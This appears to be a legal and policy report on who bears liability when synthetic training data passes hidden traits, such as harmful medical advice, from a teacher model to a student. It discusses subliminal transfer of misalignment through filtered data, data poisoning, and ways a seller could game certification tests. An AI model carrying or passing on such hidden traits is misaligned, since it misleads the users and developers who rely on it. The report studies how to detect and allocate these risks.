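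The words "as is" normally remove both implied warranties, but they don't cancel a specific factual promise in the contract. If a provenance record names Qwen3-8B as the teacher's base model, the buyer should attach the record to the contract, because agreements like Scale AI's exclude earlier statements. Once the buyer should have discovered a breach, it must report it within a reasonable time. The usual deadline for suing is four years from delivery, even if the fault stays hidden, unless the warranty explicitly covers future performance.

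If the contract is for services instead, the law generally requires only reasonable care. A seller that didn't test for hidden traits could still argue that it took reasonable care, since few sellers seem to run such tests.

A false statement can also give the buyer a claim for misrepresentation. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made a helicopter part but kept certifying that the part met the specification. The California Supreme Court let the helicopter maker sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. A data seller that knowingly names the wrong teacher model is in a similar position. Under California law, a contract cannot excuse a party's own fraud.

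German sales law generally covers data, whether or not they count as goods, because section 453 of the Civil Code extends it to rights and "other objects". The buyer of a defective dataset can demand a correction and, if that fails, reduce the price or cancel the purchase. The buyer can also claim damages unless the seller disproves fault. Under the EU's Data Act, a business on which another has imposed a data contract is not bound by terms that limit liability for gross negligence or intentional acts.

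UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has been drafting default rules for contracts to provide data. Its working group was still discussing them in March 2026, according to ICLRC's *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV*. eh.at's *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts* lists authenticity, completeness and accuracy among the draft's possible measures of quality. A dataset could meet all three and still pass a hidden trait to a model trained on it.

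### What a seller can promise about hidden traits

A seller can truthfully promise that a dataset is free of harmful content if the contract defines "harmful content" and names the filter used. To check this, the buyer can rerun the filter and read a sample. But Cloud and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass from one model to another through data that has been filtered for it.

Current tests can't support a promise that the data "transmits no unintended trait," because it would cover every possible trait, base model and training method. If a student model trained on the data gives no harmful answers in 3,000 independent trials, the seller can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.1 percent, but only for that model and that kind of question.

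Terms.Law's advice on memorisation suggests a better approach. It recommends a warranty that the seller ran a specified test, with the method set out in a schedule that the parties can update as techniques improve. The same structure would work for hidden traits:

| Promise | How the buyer can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful content, as defined by a named filter | Rerun the filter and read a sample | Hidden traits |
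| A named teacher generated every answer | Have an auditor regenerate a sample | Faults in the teacher |
| The teacher descends from Qwen3-8B | Compare the weights | Faults added by fine-tuning |
| Students trained from Qwen3-8B passed a named test | Repeat the test | Other traits, bases and training methods |
| No unintended trait will pass to any model | No complete test exists | Nothing, if the promise is true |

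In the open-weight version of the invented case, the seller could make the first three promises and pay for the test in the fourth. In the closed-teacher version, the seller could not honestly promise anything about the teacher's base model.

A seller can still accept the risk of an unknown trait. It should promise to pay if the trait appears rather than state that no trait exists, because a confident statement without evidence could be misrepresentation. The contract also needs an agreed test for whether the data caused the trait. For example, the seller might pay if three student models trained with the solutions give harmful answers at least two percentage points more often, on average, than three trained without them.

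### Dividing a $6 million loss

Suppose the solutions did cause the harmful advice, and retraining and recalling the buyer's product costs $6 million. Most of that would be for the recall, because fine-tuning on a dataset of this size is cheap. The seller has broken a warranty, but the contract caps its liability at the $400,000 price. The buyer therefore bears

$6,000,000 − $400,000 = $5,600,000

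The wasted purchase price would be a further loss. If the contract also excludes consequential losses, the buyer may recover none of the $6 million, although it could still claim up to the purchase price if the data is worthless.

The cap might not apply if the seller committed fraud. In the open-weight version, fraud would be hard to prove because the seller disclosed the shared base and the lack of hidden-trait tests. In the closed-teacher version, the seller may have lied about the teacher, but the data is then less likely to have caused the harm, and the buyer still has to prove that the lie caused its loss. The buyer would have a better claim if it had to withdraw the model because the closed model's provider sued.

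A cap of five times the price would raise the seller's maximum payment to $2 million and reduce the buyer's share to $4 million. The seller would probably charge for the extra $1.6 million of exposure. If the chance of such a loss were 2 percent, the expected cost of that exposure would be $32,000, or 8 percent of the price; at 10 percent, it would be $160,000. No one has reliable figures for this risk, but a seller that has tested its data well should be able to offer the higher cap for less.

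The higher cap also helps only if the seller can pay. The table assumes that the seller has $500,000 of its own and that any insurer accepts the claim in full:

| Contract and insurance | Seller and insurer pay | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and recall costs excluded | $0 | $6 million |
| Cap equal to the price | $400,000 | $5.6 million |
| Cap of $2 million, no insurance | $500,000 | $5.5 million |
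| Cap of $2 million, insured for $5 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| No cap, insured for $5 million | $5.5 million | $500,000 |

Liability insurance pays what the seller legally owes, so a $5 million policy adds nothing for the buyer if the contract caps the claim at $400,000 and the seller can pay that itself.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers often covered AI-related losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is changing. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of a trained model that can create content. This exclusion could apply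 to almost any claim over a dataset that such a model wrote.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by the end of July, insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. These are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said it was too early to know how each insurer would use the exclusions.

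These exclusions matter more to the injured user than to the buyer seeking $6 million, because general liability policies normally exclude recall costs anyway and do not treat electronic data as tangible property. The buyer's loss fits better under the seller's technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers customers' financial losses from a supplier's mistakes. But Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. The exclusion's definition of AI expressly includes systems that generate "derived synthetic content".

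A stronger warranty can also fall outside the seller's insurance. Armilla's *AI Insurance* warns that errors-and-omissions policies often exclude liability a company accepts by contract, which can include guarantees about AI performance. Armilla benefits from this warning because it sells specialist AI cover, but a buyer should still ask whether the seller's insurance would cover a breach of the contract's promises.

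Specialist insurance policies may fill some of the gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists specialist products with limits of $25 million and $50 million, and eight products whose public descriptions cover data poisoning. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) defines poisoning as the malicious insertion of harmful data, so a trait that the seller passed on by accident would not count. Leung and colleagues also found that most specialist products do not specifically address missing provenance. They relied mainly on public descriptions, so the actual policies may cover less.

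One product in the survey, Munich Re's aiSure, insures a performance guarantee that a company gives its customers. A similar policy could support a data seller's promise about named tests, because the insurer could examine the tests before setting a price. The insurer would find it much harder to price a promise that no unintended trait will ever pass to any model.

Insurers must also consider how many buyers received the same data. If the seller sold the solutions to ten developers, each with a $2 million cap, one hidden fault could lead to $20 million in claims. A policy with a total limit of $5 million would then provide only $500,000 per buyer. An exclusive sale would avoid this problem, but the buyer would probably pay far more.

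## Who is liable when a trained model causes harm

A liability cap in the sale contract limits what the buyer can recover from the seller, but a person harmed by the model never signed that contract. That person has to rely on tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongful harm, and especially on product liability, the part of tort law that deals with defective products.

Suppose that in the open-weight version of the invented case, the buyer licenses its model to another company, the deployer, which runs a general help app under its own brand. A user asks the app how much of a common painkiller is safe. The app answers with a dangerous dose, and the user suffers liver damage. The user could try to sue the deployer, the buyer that developed the model, the seller of the 50,000 solutions, or Alibaba, which published Qwen3-8B, the base model for both the buyer's model and the seller's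 teacher.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, now counts as a product.

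The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and companies can't claim under it, so the buyer couldn't use it to recover the $6 million cost of retraining and recall. A user who lost money on bad investment advice would have to claim under other national law.

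The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, but each member state has to write them into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden had draft laws. The survey found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

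Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian user might have to rely on the old law, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

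### The deployer and the developer

The deployer is the easiest company for the user to find. It counts as a manufacturer because it presents the app as its own, and it is liable for defects in the components it builds into the app. If the buyer supplies the model through an API, the model may also be a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. The directive treats a related service as a component when the product's manufacturer has authorised it.

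The buyer is a manufacturer too, because it developed the model. The user can claim the full amount from either company, and no contract can limit that claim. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

Both companies could argue that the user was harmed by information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself composes the advice. The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The user probably has the better argument, but the court has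 not yet decided the question.

### Can a training dataset be a component?

The seller is liable to the user only if the dataset was a defective component that made the product defective. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", including raw material, that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects to it.

That definition is broad enough to cover a dataset, and it doesn't require a component to be a product in its own right. The preamble mentions that requirement only for components added outside the manufacturer's control, which suggests that other components need not meet it. The preamble also gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, so data can be part of a product. A one-off sale of training data is not a related service, though, because the model keeps working without the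 seller.

The seller has two good replies. The first is that the preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, from product liability. The only exception covers instructions for making physical objects, such as a design for a 3D printer, and a model is not a physical object. The second is that nobody integrated the dataset into the model, because training used the text to adjust the weights and then discarded it. The user could answer that raw materials count as components even when they are unrecognisable in the finished product, as flour is in bread.

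A court could reasonably decide either way. The comparison with raw material seems more persuasive, because the buyer purchased the solutions only to make the model and nobody was meant to read them for their ideas.

Even then, the seller would have a strong defence. A component manufacturer is not liable if the finished product is defective because of its design or its manufacturer's instructions. The seller could argue that the solutions were harmless until the buyer used them to train a model from the same base model. This defence is weaker if the seller knew which base model the buyer planned to use. The seller could also argue that the 1985 rules apply to its part of the claim, because it released the dataset in March 2026 in the example record.

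### The publisher of the base model

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". Putting software on a public repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. But a company can supply software commercially without charging for it, and Alibaba sells cloud services that benefit from Qwen's popularity. It is also debatable whether a model is open-source software if its developer releases the weights but not the training data.

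Alibaba may not need the exclusion for Qwen3-8B, because it released the model in April 2025 and the new rules don't cover products already on the market. If a later open model did qualify, the user would still have a claim, because a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The exclusion would leave the user with one fewer possible defendant and the buyer with one fewer party to share the cost.

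### Evidence, presumptions and undiscoverable defects

A user cannot know how the model was trained. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the defendant may have to compile it in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

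These rules cover only evidence that the defendant has, so a user who sues only the deployer may not get the seller's records. A buyer that never asked for a provenance record has none to produce and can't be punished for that, but it may struggle to rebut the user's case or to blame the seller.

The user must normally prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both, provided the user shows they are likely. One example in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut the presumption.

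A user who sues the buyer doesn't have to explain what caused the model's fault, since a help app that recommends a dangerous dose is probably defective whatever the cause. To succeed against the seller, the user also has to show that the dataset made the model defective. It is unclear whether the presumption covers that step, because its text refers only to the link between the product's defect and the injury.

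A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Member states may restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

The defence would probably fail for a model that gives harmful answers to 3 percent of ordinary medical questions, because a tester can find that fault without knowing anything about subliminal learning. The defence is more plausible if the fault appears once in 100,000 answers or only after an unusual prompt. The seller might argue, largely correctly, that nobody can reliably find a fault by examining a dataset, but the seller could have trained a student model on the data and tested that model with questions.

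### Claims in the United States

American tort law is mainly state law. In a negligence claim, an injured user has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. In a strict product liability claim, the user has to prove that a product was defective, but not that the defendant was careless.

Courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed strict liability claims over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes the ruling as extending the reasoning of earlier social media cases to AI. The parties settled before a ruling on the merits, according to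 Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

The painkiller claim fits that distinction less easily because the content of the answer caused the injury. The user would have to argue that the design was at fault, for example because the buyer released the model without testing its medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a real case that raises a similar problem, in which a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism.

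More rulings should follow. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether the seller of a training dataset is liable to someone injured by a model trained on it.

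The seller would cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because they are technical tools, and suggested that software might also be a product. A training dataset is closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia, since its buyer uses it to make a model work.

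If the dataset is a product, the seller could be liable as the supplier of a component. American law generally requires either that the component was defective or that its supplier substantially took part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. Conway let a component claim against Google go ahead in *Garcia* because the plaintiff alleged that Google had helped to build its models into the app. She indicated that making similar technology public would not have been enough. Alibaba supplied the actual weights but had no part in the buyer's product, so the user would need to show that Qwen3-8B was defective when Alibaba released it.

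The economic loss rule generally prevents people from suing in tort for purely financial losses from a defective product. The rule doesn't affect the user with liver damage, but it blocks most of the buyer's tort claims against the seller for the cost of the recall. That leaves the buyer with contract claims unless it can prove fraud.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, while the RISE Act would protect some developers from liability if they publish information about their models. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals. California's AB 316, in force since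 January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

### Proving that the data caused the harm

Retraining the model with and without the solutions gives the best evidence against the seller. Say that the models trained with them give a harmful answer to 3 percent of medical questions and the models trained without them to 1 percent. The share of harmful answers that would not have occurred without the solutions is at least

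(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67 percent

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so it matters whether the share of harmful answers attributable to the solutions exceeds 50 percent. For the same reason, a federal appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the models trained without the solutions gave harmful answers 1.8 percent of the time, the share would fall to 40 percent and the user might lose.

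The user can offer more specific evidence than an average. Nobody can repeat a pregnancy without the drug, but a developer can retrain models with and without the solutions and give each one the user's exact conversation. If models trained with the solutions recommend the dangerous dose in 24 of 100 attempts, and models trained without them do so in 2 of 100, the share of dangerous recommendations attributable to the solutions rises to about 92 percent. This test requires the conversation log, the rest of the training data, the original settings and several models of each kind.

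Training a model without the solutions shows whether they contributed to the harm, but not whether they were faulty, because training on mathematics might weaken a model's medical safeguards whoever wrote the answers. To test for a fault in the seller's work, the buyer should also train models on answers to the same problems from the unmodified Qwen3-8B. If those models are safe, the seller's fine-tuning, instructions or filtering likely caused the harm.

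This approach breaks down when a trait has several sources. In the table, a second supplier's dataset can produce the same trait, and each percentage is an invented rate of harmful answers:

| Data used in training | Either dataset is enough | Both datasets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| The seller's only | 3% | 1% |
| The second supplier's only | 3% | 1% |
| Both | 3% | 3% |

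If either dataset alone is enough to cause the increase, removing only the seller's data or only the second supplier's changes nothing, so each supplier could claim that the harm would have happened anyway. If both datasets are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole increase, so each supplier appears fully responsible. Averaging a dataset's effect over every order of adding the data assigns each supplier one percentage point in both cases. But ten possible sources have 1,024 combinations, and training three models on each combination would take 3,072 runs.

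When subliminal learning causes harm, the seller has supplied the data and the buyer has chosen the compatible base model, so often no experiment can determine what fraction of the harm each is responsible for.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible.

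These cases would help a user who can show that both suppliers were careless, but they help less if one source is a base model whose publisher did nothing wrong. California also divided liability between drug companies by market share in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). But those companies made an identical drug, whereas two datasets on the same subject can carry very different risks.

### What a seller or buyer should have foreseen

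In a negligence claim, a defendant is generally responsible only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen. OpenAI relies on this principle in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The painkiller case involves no criminal, and any developer of a general chatbot should expect medical questions. The buyer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of subliminal learning, because it only had to foresee that the model might give dangerous advice.

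A defense of ignorance helps the seller more, because a filtered set of correct mathematics solutions looks harmless. Before Cloud and colleagues published their results in 2025, few people would have expected such a set to make a model's medical advice worse. In the example record, the seller generated the solutions in March 2026, after the first version of the paper but a few weeks before *Nature* published it. Courts often hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, as in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case. By that standard, a specialist in synthetic data should have known of the risk by March 2026, and a seller today has hardly any excuse for not knowing.

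Knowing of a risk doesn't make every precaution compulsory. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If there is a 2 percent chance that a hidden trait will cause a $1 million injury, and a test would catch half of such traits, the test is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A careful company would pay $2,000 for that test but not $50,000. The probabilities are guesses, and defendants could use the conflicting experiments to argue for lower ones, especially in the closed-teacher version. But asking which base the other party uses costs almost nothing, so skipping that question is hard to defend. Showing that other companies skip it too is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them.

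### Seller or buyer?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For hidden traits, who that is depends on the precaution. The seller knows the teacher's base model, fine-tuning and instructions, and can change them, while a buyer could discover most of this only through an expensive investigation. If the seller sells the same solutions to ten developers, one good test can protect all ten.

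The seller doesn't know how the buyer will train the model, what other data it will add, or whether the product will answer questions about medicines. The buyer can test the finished model and find a dangerous answer, whether it came from the purchased data, the base model or the buyer's own mistakes. The buyer also earns money from the product and is more likely to have the money to compensate anyone harmed.

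*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916) supports holding a developer that buys training data liable to the users of its model. A car's wooden wheel had collapsed and injured the car's owner. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. The court left open whether the wheel's manufacturer could also be liable. A developer that buys data is in much the same position as Buick, though hidden traits in data are harder to find than rotten wood in a wheel.

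If buyers bore the whole loss, sellers would have little reason to test their data or disclose the teacher's base model. The fairest division under existing law is for the buyer and deployer to compensate the user first. The seller should then reimburse them to the extent that it hid or misstated something about the teacher, or skipped a test that a careful seller would have run. A buyer that learned its model shared a base with the teacher and trained on the data anyway should bear more of the cost.

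The EU directive allows liability to be divided this way, but national law and the sale contract will determine how much the buyer recovers from the seller. A small software company can agree in advance with its customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement for a faulty component. A data seller might want the same protection, but the provision covers only software, so the seller would have to argue that its dataset is software.

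## Rules proposed for the trade in synthetic data

Existing law determines who pays after a model harms someone, but it seldom requires a data seller to name the model that generated its data (the teacher) or to test the data before sale. Five kinds of rule could change this: voluntary records, a duty to disclose the teacher's lineage, testing before sale, new liability rules, and restrictions on distillation. Most proposals concern training data in general or closed models, so they would usually have to be extended to cover sales of synthetic data.

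### Voluntary records and contracts

The lightest option requires no change to the law. The industry would agree on a standard provenance record, which sellers would attach to their contracts as a warranty. Tech Policy Press' *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* calls for standards and notes that only a few frameworks offer even early guidance. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, recommend documenting how the data was generated, including the method's assumptions and likely sources of error. A standard record would also help because, according to Mayer Brown (2026), it is unclear whether the EU's public summary must identify the model that generated a dataset.

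In the open-weight version of the invented case, a buyer that insisted on the record would have learned that both models descend from Qwen3-8B. In the closed-teacher version, the seller could refuse to fill it in, or name a false teacher and risk a warranty claim. Filling in the record takes the seller little effort. But a seller can write vague entries or find buyers that don't ask for a record, and the law on inducement gives buyers a reason not to ask. A small developer may also lack the bargaining power to insist on one. Free public datasets would carry no new duty.

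### A duty to disclose the teacher's lineage

A stricter rule would make every seller give the buyer the teacher model's exact version, base model and fine-tuning history before payment, with sensitive instructions in sealed form. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for synthetic data. The nearest equivalent is an earlier proposal for mandatory dataset reporting by vendors as well as developers, which Thakur and Hausenloy build on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of information that disclosure laws could cover. These include the names of data vendors and their contracts with developers, but the paper links neither of these to an existing law.

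In the open-weight version, the buyer would learn of the shared base without asking. In the closed-teacher version, the seller would have to admit its breach, lie or abandon the sale. Shen and colleagues suggest that having to disclose how data was created may discourage companies from generating it on platforms that forbid the practice. The duty would also weaken buyers' incentive not to ask, because they would be told anyway.

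Sellers could still lie, and American food labels show how weak enforcement can be. Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products in a 1994 government sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the responsible agencies stopped random checks. Sellers could also disclose too much. After the United States began requiring labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A data seller could similarly state that every dataset "may come from a model related to Qwen, Llama or Gemma". The rule would therefore need to make sellers name the teacher model's exact revision wherever its weights are public.

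A developer could avoid the duty by generating the data itself, though it would then know which teacher model it used. Thakur and Hausenloy point out that supply-chain rules lose their effect when the same people generate the data and train on it.

The seller would pay the small cost of the record. Small developers would benefit most, since they can't afford to investigate suppliers. The law could exempt people who post datasets outside any business, though hosting sites could still ask them to name the teacher model.

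### The software bill of materials as a precedent

Governments have already tried a similar rule for software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, a company with accurate SBOMs can look up which of its products use that component. A US executive order promoted SBOMs in 2021. US law has required them for new internet-connected medical devices since 2023, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them for most products with digital elements from December 2027.

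These measures have increased interest more than use. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, finds that organisations use SBOMs, particularly to manage vulnerabilities, but that poor tools, weak economic incentives and doubts about accuracy limit adoption. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites evidence that adoption is low but rising. Among open-source projects on GitHub that use SBOM tools, only 46 percent publish the SBOMs they generate.

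Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 people at nine companies with mature security teams. Even these companies were still in the early stages of adopting measures against attacks through software components. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, which found that some were unfamiliar with software bills of materials (SBOMs), unsure how to produce and use them, or sceptical that the industry was adopting the requirements.

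Many SBOMs are also wrong. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 SBOMs that six tools generated for 3,287 software projects. Agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84 to 12.77 percent, depending on the programming language. The tools identified package licences correctly less than 20 percent of the time.

In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a related rule requiring federal suppliers to attest that they developed software securely. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still ask for attestations and software bills of materials (SBOMs), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based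 Approach* (2026). The withdrawal is weak evidence against SBOMs, because the rule mainly concerned attestations and the complaint is the administration's opinion rather than a measurement.

A lineage record should be easier to get right than a software bill of materials (SBOM), because a dataset may have only one teacher model, while a program can have hundreds of components. But the record would be less useful after a fault appears. Software companies can check an SBOM against public lists of known flaws, and no such list exists for models' hidden traits.

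### Testing or certification before sale

Nobody appears to have proposed compulsory tests for hidden traits in datasets, so this design also extends existing proposals. The closest idea is certification of training data for copyright purposes. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) warns that such certification faces problems with effectiveness, technical feasibility, legal costs and trade secrets.

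Inspectors couldn't certify a dataset just by reading it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training student models on the paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A laboratory would instead have to train student models on the data and compare them with controls. Testing five popular base models, with three students per base trained with the data and three without, would take 30 training runs.

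The test result would also depend on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with all its parameters trained named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one trained with the smallest LoRA add-on did so 87 percent of the time. A useful certificate would have to name the base models, traits and training methods tested, and the laboratory should include the methods most likely to reveal a trait.

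The test should also include more than direct questions. Many of the student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal in everyday answers.

Regulators should be wary of certifying a training method as "safe". Feng and colleagues found that common penalties on changes to the model strengthened transfer, but Yanagisawa and colleagues' liminal training, which also uses a penalty, weakened it.

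In the open-weight version, a test on Qwen3-8B would probably have found the fault if it included medical questions. In the closed-teacher version, the solutions would probably pass, and the certificate would not show that the terms had been broken. A dishonest seller could remove only the traits that a published test checks for, or submit one dataset and deliver another, though recording the tested file's hash would make a swap detectable.

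The seller would pay for the tests first and pass on what it could to the buyer. If the tests cost $20,000, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $400,000 sale but double the cost of a $20,000 one. Free datasets bring in no money for tests, so they could carry an "untested" label while a public laboratory checked the most downloaded ones. A buyer with several datasets for one task could use a cheaper safeguard. Egan and colleagues describe a method by Narang and colleagues that keeps a trait out of the answers when only a minority of the datasets carry it, although training on those datasets can still pass it on.

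### Liability without prior duties

Lawmakers could let sellers decide what to disclose and test, but hold them liable if their data causes harm. The House draft that Law360 reported in October would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the EU's new directive already holds manufacturers liable without fault. Neither singles out data sellers, so making them directly liable to injured users would go further than either.

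In the open-weight version, the user would no longer have to argue that a dataset is a component of a product, but would still have to prove that the dataset caused the harm, possibly without records. The rule would change little in the closed-teacher version, because the data is less likely to have caused the harm and breaking a provider's terms doesn't injure the user.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main trade-off in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. It works badly when they can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. All of this applies to data sellers. Suppose a seller with $500,000 faces a 2 percent chance of causing a $6 million loss:

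Expected loss: 0.02 × $6,000,000 = $120,000

Seller's share: 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

A $20,000 test that halved the risk would save $60,000 on average, but the seller would get only $5,000 of that saving, so it would skip the test. A buyer that expects to bear the rest of the loss might pay for the test if it knows about the risk. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, though insurers may not offer suitable cover.

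A seller could deliberately keep little money in the company that signs its contracts. Liability could also deter volunteers from publishing free datasets, so an exemption for non-commercial releases would make sense. Small developers would face higher insurance costs or go without cover.

### Restrictions on distillation

H.R. 8283 is the main proposal to penalise distillation itself. Hansen supports it partly because it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, takes the opposite view. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes Tan as saying "I would do nothing" and suggesting that there could be "an American distillation regime".

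Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse penalties with an economic model. A competitor buys *n* tokens from a leading company at price *p*, trains on them and sells access to its own model. Its profit is

revenue from users − *n* × *p*

A penalty *F* subtracts a further *D*(*n*) × *F* on average, where *D*(*n*) is the chance of detection and rises with the number of tokens *n*. If detection is reliable enough, some finite penalty always stops distillation altogether.

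The same reasoning applies to the seller in the closed-teacher version, which spends $1,500 on tokens and earns $400,000. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed

($400,000 − $1,500) / 0.1 = $3,985,000

That is about eight times the assets of the seller in the liability example.

Sen and colleagues also find that deterring the competitor hurts users, because the leading company can then charge a monopoly price. Their economic model has only two companies and assumes that the student can never match its teacher. In practice, rival developers and open-weight models would probably limit the damage. Sen and colleagues suggest that the leading company could instead distil a cheaper model of its own, which would preserve some competition. But if the new model shared a base with its teacher, hidden traits would pass to it more easily.

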